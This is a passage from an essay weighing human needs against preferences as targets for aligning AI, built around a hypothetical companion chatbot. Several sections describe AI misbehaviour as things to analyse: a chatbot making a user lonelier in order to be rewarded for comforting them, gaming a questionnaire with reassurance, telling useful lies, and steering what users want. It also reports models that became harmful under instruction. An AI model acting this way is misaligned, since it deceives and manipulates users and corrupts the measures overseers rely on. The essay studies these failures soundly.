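A list of needs can help a learner in another way. Abbeel and Ng's system learns to do about as well as the person it watches, so, as Syed and Schapire point out, it will do almost as badly when that person does badly. A system that learned from the newcomer's evenings would recommend more evenings like them.

Syed and Schapire's own algorithm can do better than the person if its designers know which features are good, even if they don't know how much each one matters. A list of needs provides roughly this information. It identifies company and health as good for someone who is short of them, but doesn't specify how to trade one against the other. The algorithm selects the plan that improves most on the person's own behaviour when each plan is judged by the feature weights least favourable to it.

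| | Company | Health | Smallest gain over now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The newcomer's evenings now | 0.3 | 0.5 | |
| Late nights out | 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Early walks with a group | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

In this invented example, the algorithm chooses the early walks because they score higher than the newcomer's present evenings on both company and health, so they are an improvement however the two are weighted. The late nights would be much better for someone who cares mainly about company, but worse for someone who cares mainly about health. The method can also work without demonstrations, by picking the plan whose lowest score is highest, which is again the walks, by 0.6 to 0.4.

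Because it is cautious, the system passes up the large gain in company to avoid a small loss of health. The choice also depends on the scales, since the smallest gain might have been on a different need if the developers had measured health out of ten. And the algorithm still treats more of a good feature as always better, which isn't true of needs that people can fully meet.

### Objectives that stop at enough

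An animal that has drunk enough water gains nothing from more. In 2014 the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used this idea to connect reinforcement learning with homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps things like water and temperature at suitable levels. Let hᵢ be the current level of quantity i and hᵢ* its ideal level. They define the animal's drive as

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

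The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. Suppose an animal is three units short of food and nothing else, with n = 4 and m = 3. Eating the first unit of food has a reward of 1.8, the second 1.5 and the third 1.0. Eating a fourth takes the animal past the ideal level, so the reward is −1.0.

One shortage also affects how much it is worth to relieve another. For an animal that is one unit short of food and has plenty of water, a unit of food is worth 1.0. If the animal is also two units short of water, the food is worth only about 0.05, so the animal does far better to drink first. An objective of this kind directs effort to the largest shortage, which is what advocates of needs usually want.

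Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this reward over time keeps its drive as low as it can. Writing D₀ for the drive at the start and Dₜ for the drive after t steps, the total discounted reward is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The only way to raise this total is to lower the later drives. This matters because a companion chatbot could make the newcomer lonelier and then comfort them. If the chatbot were rewarded for each bit of comfort, it could gain from this cycle. If it were rewarded for the reduction in drive, it would lose as much when the newcomer became lonelier as it gained when they recovered, and with γ below 1 the later gain would count for less than the earlier loss.

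The formula requires some changes to suit human needs. It penalises too much as heavily as too little, which makes sense for body temperature but not for safety. For a need like safety, a designer could count only shortfalls. The designer would also have to decide how much is enough, which biology largely determines for water but not for company.

A system given such an objective may still not pursue it. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and colleagues asked language models to keep quantities near a target in simple text-based simulations. In many runs the models did well for a while, then began to push a quantity up without limit or concentrated on one objective and neglected the others. Once this started, they usually didn't recover. These results show that a model can understand an instruction to stop at enough and still fail to follow it. The simulations were artificial and the models are now well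 over a year old, so we can't infer how often current models fail this way.

### Two hours to spend

Suppose the system can arrange two hours a week for the newcomer, who is two hours short of exercise and two hours short of company. The developers give exercise a weight of 1.0 and company a weight of 0.9. If x is the number of hours of exercise, a linear objective maximises

1.0x + 0.9(2 − x)

Every hour moved from company to exercise adds 0.1, so all the time goes to exercise and the newcomer sees nobody. The weights are nearly equal, but one need gets everything. A squared-shortfall objective instead minimises

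1.0(2 − x)² + 0.9x²

The first term is the remaining shortfall of exercise and the second is the remaining shortfall of company. The total is lowest when x = 2/1.9, or about 1.05 hours, which leaves 0.95 hours for company.

| Exercise and company (hours) | Linear score (higher is better) | Squared shortfall (lower is better) | Preferences with diminishing returns (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
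| 2 and 0 | 2.00 | 3.60 | 1.41 |
| 1.05 and 0.95 | 1.91 | 1.89 | 1.90 |
| 0 and 2 | 1.80 | 4.00 | 1.27 |

The last column is based on how much the newcomer likes exercise and company, without reference to needs. It assumes that satisfaction grows with the square root of the time spent on each, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. A system that maximised satisfaction would choose about 1.1 hours of exercise and 0.9 of company. If satisfaction grew with the logarithm of the time instead, the system would choose exactly the same split as under the squared-shortfall objective. The balance therefore comes from the shape of the objective, and developers can get it without learning anything about needs.

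The two approaches give different results when there is more time. With six hours to give, a machine using the squared-shortfall objective meets both needs in four hours and leaves two free, while one using the square-root objective fills all six. But a developer could cap preferences too, so this difference also comes from the shape of the objective.

This approach works less well when the newcomer's wants change. Suppose after a year with the chatbot they care so little for company that its weight in the preference system falls to 0.1. With the logarithm, the system would give them 1.8 hours of exercise and 0.2 hours of company. Diminishing returns keep the system from dropping company altogether, but no choice of curve can show that the old weight was better. A system that pursued needs would lower the weight only in response to evidence about how the newcomer was doing, so it would have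 to measure how well their needs were met.

### What flourishing benchmarks score

Developers who want to know whether a system is good for people mostly have to rely on benchmarks, which run the same tests on many models. Several recent benchmarks concern flourishing, which includes needs but also much that people can do without. *Positive Alignment* (2026) calls for AI systems that understand, model and enhance flourishing, to complement work on preventing harm.

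*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) tests 28 language models on 1,229 questions about character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three-quarters of the questions have fixed correct answers, and many come from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. Those on health, for example, cover anatomy, medicine and nutrition. For the remaining questions, models give advice in their own words, and other language models grade it while acting as experts. A high score shows that a model knows useful facts and gives advice that another model approves of, but the researchers did not check whether the advice helped anyone.

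The two kinds of question can produce very different scores for the same model. On character, GPT-4o mini answered 6% of the fixed-answer questions correctly, but its written advice scored 85%. The fixed-answer questions came from an MMLU set with four options each, so guessing would have scored about 25%, and eleven of the 28 models did worse than that. Scores so far below chance suggest a problem with how the models understood or answered the questions, more than a lack of character. The 85% isn't much better as evidence of character, because GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges.

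Hilliard and colleagues combine the scores for the seven areas with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the seventh root. This suits the idea that one need can't make up for another. A model with 90 in six areas and 10 in the seventh would have an ordinary average of 79 but a geometric mean of 66. The low score would reduce the model's overall result without disqualifying it, since 66 would still have put it among the better models in the study.

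The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall and 43 on faith. Without faith, its geometric mean would have been 78. The benchmark draws on the work of Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who sees religious community as a path to flourishing, not one of its main components. Gloo, the company that directed the research, added faith as a separate area, citing surveys by an organisation that studies faith and culture.

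Other benchmarks test how models behave under pressure. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* describes HumaneBench, which tests models on 800 realistic scenarios. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* reports that these involve people such as teenagers worried about their bodies and people in unhealthy relationships. Two-thirds of the models became harmful when the researchers simply told them to disregard well-being. How well a model serves people's needs may therefore depend on the instructions it gets from the company that deploys it.

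The largest of these benchmarks is ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and its partners released in 2026. *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* lists 809 behaviours, 460 good and 349 bad. Each behaviour has six scenarios, in which a language model plays a user who talks to the tested model over several turns. Testing ten models produces 48,540 conversations, which another language model judges.

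| What ImpactBench measured | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Showing good behaviours, overall | 68.7% |
| Avoiding bad behaviours, overall | 53.1% |
| Avoiding bad behaviours, learning and skills | 16.3% |
| Avoiding bad behaviours, physical health | 34.9% |
| Not using pet names and endearments, in emotional conversations | 13.3% |
| Not urging the user to keep talking, in emotional conversations | 1.7% |

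The simulated users were deliberately trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the figures for companion chatbots in the last row, though they look alarming, don't show how often such behaviour happens in ordinary use. Longer conversations revealed things that single answers would have hidden. For example, one model began by asking a student for their own ideas and ended by writing the whole essay.

Experts agreed with the automated judge in about four-fifths of the assessments, but they didn't always agree with one another. When an outside panel rated a sample, agreement on some behaviours was barely above chance. We should expect this if reasonable people disagree about whether, say, a warm remark encourages dependence. MIT Media Lab acknowledges that a model can pass a test of supporting autonomy without making any user more autonomous, and calls for research linking the scores to what happens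 to real people.

The benchmarks can also reward opposite behaviour. Hilliard and colleagues give the same minimum score to a harmful answer and to one that merely defers to someone else. In ImpactBench, models lost many of their points on physical health because they offered diagnoses and recommended medication without involving a clinician. Training a chatbot to do well on the first benchmark might make it do worse on the second, and neither score would show which version left people healthier.

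### When the score improves and the need does not

Developers who compete on a score have reason to raise it by any means that work. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that private testing and other kinds of gaming distort the public rankings in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Developers could game scores for flourishing too. Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark includes a question about retirement savings, and if the answer mentions talking to family, the judge for relationships also scores it. A developer could train a model to add a nice sentence about family to all its financial advice, even for users who have no family to talk to.

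A deployed system could learn to game a measure without anyone intending it. Suppose the companion chatbot has ten units of effort and its developers measure the newcomer's company with a questionnaire. Each unit spent arranging meetings raises both the newcomer's real company and their score by 1. Each unit spent telling them how connected they seem raises the score by 2 but doesn't change their real company. If the system's objective rises linearly with the score, it spends all ten units on reassurance, for a score of 20. If the objective stops rising at 10, it spends five units on reassurance and stops. The cap halves the reassurance, but the newcomer is as alone as before and the system has no reason to do more.

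Human and Watkins similarly worry that a system that knows a lot about people's needs could manipulate their beliefs about what they need and whether they have it.

A second measure helps if the same trick doesn't affect it. The developers could also record how many evenings the newcomer spends with other people, and score the system on whichever measure is lower. Reassurance alone would then not raise the score. But the system might still learn to raise the count of evenings by filling the diary with gatherings where the newcomer sits in a corner, and to raise the questionnaire result through reassurance.

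Developers could keep one measure out of training, such as interviews with a sample of users, and check whether it improves along with the others. This check works only if they don't also use the interviews to choose between systems. If ten versions of the chatbot were equally good and the interviews contained some random error, the version that scored highest would on average look about one and a half standard errors better than it was. The developers would have to interview new users to find out whether that version had helped anyone.

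## Who decides what a person needs

Suppose the interviews go well, and newcomers whose chatbot steers them towards walking groups are less isolated than those whose chatbot just keeps talking. Some of the newcomers who were steered will still ask for the old version back. If the developers refuse for those users' benefit, that is paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Many people object to paternalism even when it works.

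### The case for letting people choose

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of choice in *On Liberty* (1859). He agreed that people should learn from what others have discovered about how to live, but thought each adult must work out which lessons apply to them. Other people's experience may be too narrow, or they may have misinterpreted it. Even if they interpreted it correctly, the lesson may not suit a particular person. Someone who merely follows advice also gets no practice in choosing, even when the advice suits them.

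A list of needs summarizes other people's experience, so Mill's doubts apply to it. Much of the evidence for psychological needs comes from students, and even if people benefit from company on average, some may gain nothing from it. The newcomer may also know things that no questionnaire covers. For example, they may have just left a bad marriage and find it restful to talk only to a machine for a month.

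Mill's argument that people know their own interests best is weaker for someone who can't stop scrolling or has undiagnosed diabetes. But the right to choose may not depend on choosing well. A woman may be right that her sister would be better off leaving her boyfriend, but that doesn't entitle her to delete his number from her sister's phone. If users have a similar right, better evidence about their needs gives an AI system more to tell them, but no more authority to override their choices.

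Mill made exceptions, which the textbook chapter *Individual Freedom* reprints, for people who still need others to look after them and for whole societies he considered "backward". He thought a despot could legitimately rule such societies if the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. Mill worked for the East India Company, which governed much of India. His second exception shows how much power goes to whoever decides which people can't yet judge for themselves.

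The economist John Harsanyi defended what he called preference autonomy. As de Vita explains in *Individual preferences and social justice*, this principle makes a person's own wants the standard for what is good for them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi limits the principle to informed preferences. On his account, a man with pneumonia who asks for the wrong drug really prefers the one that would cure him. An addict who decides after careful thought to quit, and seeks medical help, really prefers quitting even if he keeps giving in. But if he decides after equally careful thought to carry on, Harsanyi accepts that too. He mentions that Freud, dying painfully, refused strong painkillers because he wanted to think clearly.

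Harsanyi also explains why satisfying people's preferences differs from making them feel satisfied. People want real love and success, and would not accept a convincing illusion instead. A lonely person who wants friends therefore doesn't get what they want from a chatbot that makes them feel loved. Someone who thinks AI should learn preferences can make this point without appealing to needs.

*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* objects that Harsanyi's argument, taken to its conclusion, makes happiness the standard, because when people care about one another, adding up their satisfied preferences counts some things several times. If a man and his five friends all want him to be happy, this method counts his happiness six times but a friendless person's only once. A designer could avoid this by counting only people's wishes about their own lives, but would then ignore some things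 people care about a great deal.

Preferences have another advantage when people disagree about how to live. If one user wants to pray more and another wants to leave the church, a system that follows preferences can help both without taking a view on religion. The flourishing benchmark that scores faith separately can't be neutral in that way.

### Looking for the rational self

Harsanyi relies on informed preferences, and so do many replies to the evidence that people choose badly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt that such preferences always exist. They discuss an experiment in which researchers asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the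 median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losses weigh more heavily on people than gains, but they can't say which price is the mistake.

Some economists try to correct such choices by asking what a person would choose with full information and attention, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this chooser the "inner rational agent" and doubt that people have one. They describe Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But no rule of reasoning determines how much pleasure a given amount of health is worth, so he may be unable to rank the two foods. In that case,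 he could take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

The newcomer may be in Joe's position, wanting the chatbot at eleven at night and friends at Sunday lunch in a café full of families. A developer could ask about the newcomer's deeper aims, but Sugden argues in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* that people's sense of what matters can also change with the moment.

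Two replies try to defend informed preferences. Thoma (2020) examines how economists could keep to an anti-paternalist ideal despite such inconsistencies. In Sugden's account of her view, they should ask what a person would conclude by reasoning well from their current interests. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes to describe corrected preferences through structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the odd assumption that people have a hidden reasoner inside them. But a student who valued the mug at $3.12 in both conditions would be as consistent as one who valued it at $7.12 in both, so the developer can't use consistency alone to decide which wish to follow.

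Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are mistakes, such as buying the same electricity on a more expensive tariff. Sugden is less willing to say this about investments. In one experiment, people valued some investments described by their final payout and equivalent ones described by their rate of return. $100 growing at 5% a year for 14 years pays about $198, but people who don't understand compound interest may value the two descriptions differently. The researchers trusted the valuations based on the payout. Sugden replies that neither description is more correct. He seems to go too far here, because someone who doesn't realise that the money would nearly double is missing a fact.

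His criticism is strongest when people have the facts and still waver. Needs may help there. If years without company would seriously harm the newcomer, that is a reason to give more weight to the wish they have at Sunday lunch, whatever their mood when someone asks. But one slice of cake does Joe no serious harm, so a list of needs doesn't settle his case either.

Sugden concludes that people should have more opportunities. He compares this to choosing a pension at 30. A larger pension is better even for someone who doesn't yet know whether they will want to spend it on a cruise, care, their children or stray dogs. In a review of Sugden's book *The Community of Advantage*, Godden points to its premise that each person is the final authority on their own interests. That premise is itself a moral claim, though an attractive one.

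In *Taking psychology seriously*, Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025) draw on self-determination theory and call Sugden's proposal a step in the right direction but insufficient. Sugden had answered a similar criticism by comparing a person's sense of agency to health. Both matter to most people, but he wants each person to decide how far to pursue them. He concedes that he wrote little about people who know they lack self-control and want to limit their own options. He also hadn't considered how one person's opportunities can change other people's wants, as when a new hypermarket changes its customers' tastes and the change spreads through the town. A habit of staying in with a chatbot could spread through a block of flats in the same way.

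Sugden does allow some protection against error, if people accept that they make the error. Most customers would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who made companies display the important clauses. He is more doubtful about forcing manufacturers to sell more efficient cars on the grounds that buyers neglect fuel costs, since buyers may not agree that they do. A chatbot's developers could apply the same test by telling users how late people tend to stay up talking to it, then asking whether they want a reminder to stop.

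But no assistant can avoid steering altogether. The law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler point out that a cafeteria manager has to put something at the front of the counter. Similarly, an assistant that suggests the choir, the walking group and another chat must mention one of them first. The goal of giving the newcomer all three opportunities doesn't determine the order.

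### When someone else writes the list

Infante and colleagues contrast correcting a mistake with a parent limiting a two-year-old's chocolate. The child is right about liking chocolate, but the parent overrides that desire for the sake of the child's health. A developer who follows a list of needs against a user's wishes is in the parent's position. This is at least more candid than claiming that the user secretly agrees, but the developer still has to explain who gave them a parent's authority over the user.

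Ferenc Fehér, Ágnes Heller and György Márkus, philosophers who had left communist Hungary, made the political version of this objection in *Dictatorship over Needs* (1983). They argued that in Soviet-type societies the ruling apparatus decided what people needed, and people had no proper market or free elections through which to disagree. Heller also argued that nobody is far enough outside society to sort other people's needs into true and false ones.

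A needs-based chatbot could share one feature of that arrangement, even though the company behind it has no secret police and users can delete the app. When the newcomer says they don't want company, the developers can say the newcomer has adapted to being alone. That is sometimes true, but if they explain every refusal this way, no user can ever give them evidence that their list of needs is wrong. To avoid this, the developers would need to say in advance what would change their minds, such as isolated users who refuse company and stay healthy for years.

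The political theorist Nancy Fraser was concerned with how people interpret needs. In an essay from the late 1980s, she observed that nearly everyone agrees that homeless people need shelter, but people disagree about whether that means a warm grating where the police will leave them alone, a bed in a hostel or a permanent home. Fraser thought that experts and officials tend to turn such political disputes into administrative ones and treat the people concerned as cases. She wanted to keep talk of needs, but she wanted those people to help interpret their own needs, and justified claims to become rights.

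Her point applies to the word "company". The newcomer may be lonely because they are shy, because they work nights, or because the last café in the district has closed. A chatbot can suggest a choir, but it can't change their shifts or reopen the café. Its developers therefore have reason to treat loneliness as a problem with the lonely person, even if their list of needs is correct.

An error in a developer's list of needs is more serious when the list governs many users. A social worker with a mistaken idea of what people need might affect a hundred clients, and other social workers probably make different mistakes. If a chatbot has 100 million users and its list is wrong for one in a hundred, it will push a million people in the same wrong direction. The error would also become harder to detect. Mill valued unusual ways of life partly as experiments, and if every assistant nudged solitary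 people towards company, researchers would have fewer contented solitary people to study.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems with different norms than one aligned with humanity's pooled preferences. Variety among systems would also limit the damage from a bad list of needs, unless developers all trained their systems to do well on the same flourishing benchmark.

### Choice as something people need

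Advocates of needs can answer that most of their lists already include autonomy, so a system that overrides people's choices fails to meet one of their needs. Doyal and Gough define autonomy as mental competence, which a person can keep despite a good deal of interference, but other lists include having a say in one's own life.

The answer only partly succeeds, because a system that scores autonomy can trade it for other needs. Suppose that ending tonight's conversation at midnight, against the newcomer's wishes, lowers the score for autonomy by 0.3 and raises the score for sleep by 0.5. The system ends the conversation, for a net gain of 0.2. If the developers double the weight on autonomy, the result is −0.1 and the conversation continues. The newcomer has no right to decide in either case. Gabriel describes rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, which don't readily fit into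 this kind of sum. He warns that they may be hard to guarantee in a system that learns mainly by optimising. Putting autonomy on the list therefore doesn't answer a newcomer who objects that the evening is theirs to spend.

Capabilities come closer, because people may decline to use them. A system that aimed at them would find the newcomer a choir, check the buses and offer an introduction, then accept a refusal. In practice this is close to what Sugden wants, except that advocates of capabilities say which opportunities matter most, which helps an assistant decide what to mention first. This approach is a good answer to the charge of paternalism for most adults, but it does little for someone who wants to stop talking to the chatbot every night and can't. That person could still ask for a limit in advance.

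Neither reply settles who writes the list, which could come from public deliberation instead of a company. Gabriel considers several ways of finding principles that people could accept as fair. One starts from human rights, which have supporters in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the most widely supported rights mostly forbid things, such as violence. Rights to food, shelter, health care and education have less support, though they would guide a needs-based system much better. Another method, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to consider what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel tentatively suggests that they would want opportunities for human control, because they would know they had their own lives to lead.

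Real deliberation has been less even-handed. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. Private companies had produced the largest share of the documents, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. A list of needs from a similar process would deserve little more authority than one developer's list. Including more people from those regions would help, but even a fair vote leaves a minority living with a list they opposed. Being able to switch off suggestions based on the list would matter more to them than having had a vote.

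### Gabriel's three objections

Gabriel has other objections to aligning AI with people's interests, and they have little to do with who defines those interests. An account of interests doesn't settle whose interests count or how to trade off different people's claims, and it may overlook things that matter apart from anyone's interests.

He gives two examples of acts that may serve someone's interests without being permissible. Theft may benefit the thief, and punishing an innocent scapegoat may prevent violence in a society. Ordinary sharing raises the problem too. Suppose a volunteer service can spend an evening either reducing one very isolated man's shortage of company from ten hours to eight, or relieving five people who are each one hour short. Measured by the total reduction in hours, helping the five is better, by 5 to 2. If each person's shortage is squared first, helping the isolated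 man is better, by 36 to 5. Both sums use the same list of needs, and choosing between them is a judgement about justice.

Preferences don't avoid this either. Three neighbours who share one activity might rank a choir, a walk and a film like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Choir | Walk | Film |
| Ben | Walk | Film | Choir |
| Cem | Film | Choir | Walk |

Two of the three prefer the choir to the walk, two prefer the walk to the film, and two prefer the film to the choir. If they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. Gabriel notes that theorists since Condorcet have found many such results, where any consistent rule for combining rankings breaks some seemingly mild condition. De Vita concludes that comparing people's well-being requires a moral standard that isn't subjective. Needs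 could supply part of that standard, since two people's hunger is easier to compare than the strength of their wishes.

If anything, the question of whose interests count favours needs over preferences. Nobody can ask people who will be born in 2200 what they prefer, but they will almost certainly need clean water. Animals have needs too. A preference-based system includes future people only as far as people alive now care about them, and Gabriel expects people to care less about those in the distant future. An advocate of needs still has to decide how much a hen's needs count against a human's, and a list of human needs won't help with that.

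The objection about the environment still holds. A system that aims at human needs will protect a wetland only while it cleans somebody's water or gives somebody pleasure, even if the wetland has value of its own. A preference-based system does better, because many people want a species to survive even if they will never see it, and the system can count that wish. But it would stop counting the species' survival if people stopped caring, so it doesn't recognise nature's own value either. This omission hardly matters for a companion chatbot, but it would matter a great deal for a system that planned land use.

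### Are human goods facts?

Some people who write about alignment think this dispute gives too much weight to what anyone would agree to. They draw on natural law, a tradition associated with Thomas Aquinas, and hold that people discover what is good for human beings. A heart that can't pump blood is defective, whatever anyone prefers, and they think people can likewise use medicine, psychology and history to find out what makes human beings flourish. They also argue that a standard based on human nature is more secure than preferences or invented rules, which get their authority from people and so can be replaced by whoever gains control of the system.

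The realists also have an answer to Gabriel's scapegoat. Gabriel treats well-being as something to weigh across people, but they think that using an innocent person as a mere means violates that person's good, so they don't weigh it against the good of others. But the example of the heart doesn't support this step. Biology can show that the scapegoat suffers harm, but it takes a moral argument of the kind Gabriel was asking for to show that preventing a massacre wouldn't justify that harm.

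Critics also point out that organs have several functions and that human minds vary, which makes defects harder to identify than the example of the heart suggests. Realists reply that human nature allows for variation, but somebody still has to decide which variations are defects. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. A realist can fairly say that the psychiatrists were wrong about a fact, and it is hard to explain what was wrong with the classification if there are no facts about what harms people. But the psychiatrists had the authority of experts while they were wrong.

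So realism may be correct about needs without showing who should act on them. Gabriel adds that even people who had found the true morality could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Facts about human nature also don't protect a system from capture, because a new owner can train it on a false account of human nature.

### Judgements inside the preference data

Even if a system learns what people prefer rather than what they need, someone has to decide which preferences count. Gabriel asks whose behaviour a system should learn from, and whether the data should leave out people who are clearly unethical or unreasonable. If it includes them, the system learns from people who wish others harm, but excluding them requires someone to set a standard of reasonableness. Harsanyi excludes "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsive wish to wash one's hands, or a taste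 that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable. He may well be right about both, but he needs a view of what the person is truly like to tell a spurious preference from a real one.

Developers can decide a moral question even through routine data cleaning. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a flattering reply and 40 prefer a frank one. With β = 1, the fitted gap in utility is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in favour of flattery. The developers then discard 30 raters as careless because they answered in under two seconds. If 25 of those preferred flattery, 35 raters remain on each side and the gap falls to zero. The rule looks technical, but while the quick raters may have been careless, they may also have known at once what they liked.

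Gabriel's objections about trade-offs and about whose interests count therefore apply to preferences as well, as does part of the objection about power. A preference-based system does protect users in one way, because repeatedly refusing a suggestion adds to the evidence against it. A needs-based system can offer the same protection only if its developers let refusals count. But users can read and dispute a published list of needs, whereas few would know about a rule on answers given in under two seconds. Developers could publish such rules too, along with how much each one changes the result.

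## Targets that combine preferences and needs

The companion chatbot's makers could aim for something between giving the newcomer whatever they ask for and enforcing a list of needs, and researchers have proposed several such targets. Some involve correcting or limiting people's preferences, while others involve finding the reasons behind them or restricting how far a system may change them. Under nearly all of these proposals, the chatbot would still talk to the newcomer tonight. They differ on what it should do in a year, when the newcomer may have stopped wanting other company.

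### Correcting the preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe three ways a system could estimate informed preferences. It can assume that people have stable tastes but are still discovering them, so it might suggest that the newcomer try the walking group once. It can correct for false beliefs, for instance if the newcomer wrongly thinks the choir holds auditions. Or it can treat people as reasoners with limited time, and predict what they would conclude if they thought for longer.

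Developers can also ask people what they would want if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, consider such questions only a partial improvement on ratings given in the moment, because people's existing beliefs also affect their answers. A newcomer who is sure that choir singers are cliquish may struggle to imagine wanting to join a friendly choir.

The repair works only for preferences that change through learning or reasoning. Suppose the newcomer wants friends in the first month and is content with the chatbot for the next eleven, and learning more facts would not change either wish at the time. Neither wish is better informed than the other. A system could treat the newcomer as twelve monthly selves and add up what they want, but the contented selves would outnumber the first by eleven to one. The system could raise the total further by making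 the newcomer content in the first week, so this method also gives it an incentive to influence what the newcomer wants. Giving the first self more weight would reduce that incentive, but it would also hold the newcomer to a wish they may have outgrown for good reasons.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preferences also can't determine what counts as full information. The newcomer might need to know only that the choir has no auditions, or they might also need to know what a year with good friends in this city is like. They can't learn the second by being told, so the developers would have to guess how knowing it would change the newcomer's mind.

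### A floor with free choice above it

A developer could instead require the system to meet people's needs up to some level and let preferences decide the rest. Suppose the system plans seven evenings a week. The newcomer gives an evening with the chatbot 3 points and an evening with the walking group 2. The developers estimate that a walk provides 1 unit of company and a chat provides 0.25, and they require at least 3 units a week. One walk and six chats provide only 2.5, so the system has to plan at least two walks.

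| Plan | Company | Preference score, first month | Preference score a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chats | 1.75 | 21 | 21 |
| Five chats and two walks | 3.25 | 19 | 15 |

The last column assumes that the newcomer has lost all interest in walking, so a walk scores 0. A system that followed preferences would plan seven chats in both periods. With the floor, it would plan two walks in both, although they would now lower the newcomer's total by 6 points instead of 2. Adding a bonus for company instead works less well. With 2 points for each unit of company, a walk would be worth 4 and a chat 3.5 in the first month, so the system would plan seven walks. A year later, a walk would be worth only 2, so the system would plan none.

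The floor only limits how many evenings the chatbot can take over, so the system still has an incentive to influence the newcomer's preferences. If it made the newcomer fonder of the chatbot, so that a chat scored 4, the score for the first-month plan with two walks would rise from 19 to 24. The system could also gain by talking the newcomer into whichever activity met the floor with the smallest loss of score.

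A hard floor also can't be met if the newcomer refuses to walk, because seven chats provide less than 3 units. Withdrawing the chatbot would leave the newcomer with no company. The developers would need a fallback, such as having the chatbot keep talking and occasionally mention the walking group.

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard for AI systems that isn't based on needs. In their paper, subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", competence is the objective, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are the constraints. They judge competence by results, such as whether a business plan produces a business, rather than by how much people like the advice. Beyond this minimum, they say a system should adapt to local customs and to reasonable disagreements about values, such as how much to rely on one's family in old age. They note that other researchers, including Gabriel, also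 want limits on preferences but base those limits on human rights or public deliberation.

Under these rules, the chatbot couldn't falsely tell the newcomer that it had missed them, or agree just to please them that nobody in the city was worth knowing. It could still talk with them until two in the morning. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count, so a chatbot that provided pleasant evenings would be competent if those were the goal. If the newcomer had given up on having friends, these minimum requirements wouldn't make the chatbot raise the subject.

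Kazeev and Phan do discuss adaptation, but by whole societies. In surveys they cite, about nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. They see such preferences as sensible adaptations to bad institutions, and worry that an AI system trained on them would help sustain those institutions. But people can call a practice common without approving of it, so their other figure is more relevant. Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work was never justifiable. Even so, a jobseeker who uses a cousin's influence may be in the same position as the family that took the cash to pay the rent. A system that refused to help might judge the institution correctly and still leave that person without a job.

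Their constraints are practical because a system can always satisfy them by declining a request, since silence is not false and is usually lawful. Declining does not always satisfy a floor of needs, because a system can harm the newcomer by failing to act. This makes a floor of needs much harder to write as a rule.

Anyone who sets a floor of needs should probably adopt the honesty constraint too. Kazeev and Phan observe that a system rewarded for good results would learn to tell useful lies, since exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to take it. The companion chatbot might learn to say that the walking group had asked after the newcomer when it hadn't. A constraint rules out that lie however much good it would do, whereas weighing honesty against other goals would allow the lie if it brought the newcomer enough company.

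They choose their constraints partly because each can be judged by a standard other than people's preferences. Accuracy, for example, is judged against the facts. Some needs would also meet this criterion. Whether years of isolation shorten people's lives doesn't depend on what anybody prefers, although deciding where to set a floor does require judgement.

### What a good companion would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train chatbots to meet the standards of a role, even when they describe the method as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would like to hear it themselves. Someone who hates being told to go to bed might still say that a good companion would remind them of an early shift. On this view, the target of training is the standard, and the ratings are evidence about what it requires.

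They suggest that a good assistant would:

- admit uncertainty about what a person wants, and avoid assuming that a wish in one situation carries over to another;
- recognise that some choices are hard, and help the person to make them without pretending to know which option is best;
- respect the person's values, which may take priority over what they ask for at the moment, and let those values grow without manipulating them;
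- respect other people, and refuse to help someone harm them.

If the newcomer had said on Sunday that they wanted to make friends, the companion chatbot could remind them of this when they asked for another hour on Tuesday night, then let them decide. This is a sensible way to treat most adults, but it works only if the newcomer has stated such a goal. A person who had stopped hoping for friends would not have told the chatbot they wanted any, unless the standard for companions also required it to ask about life outside the conversation.

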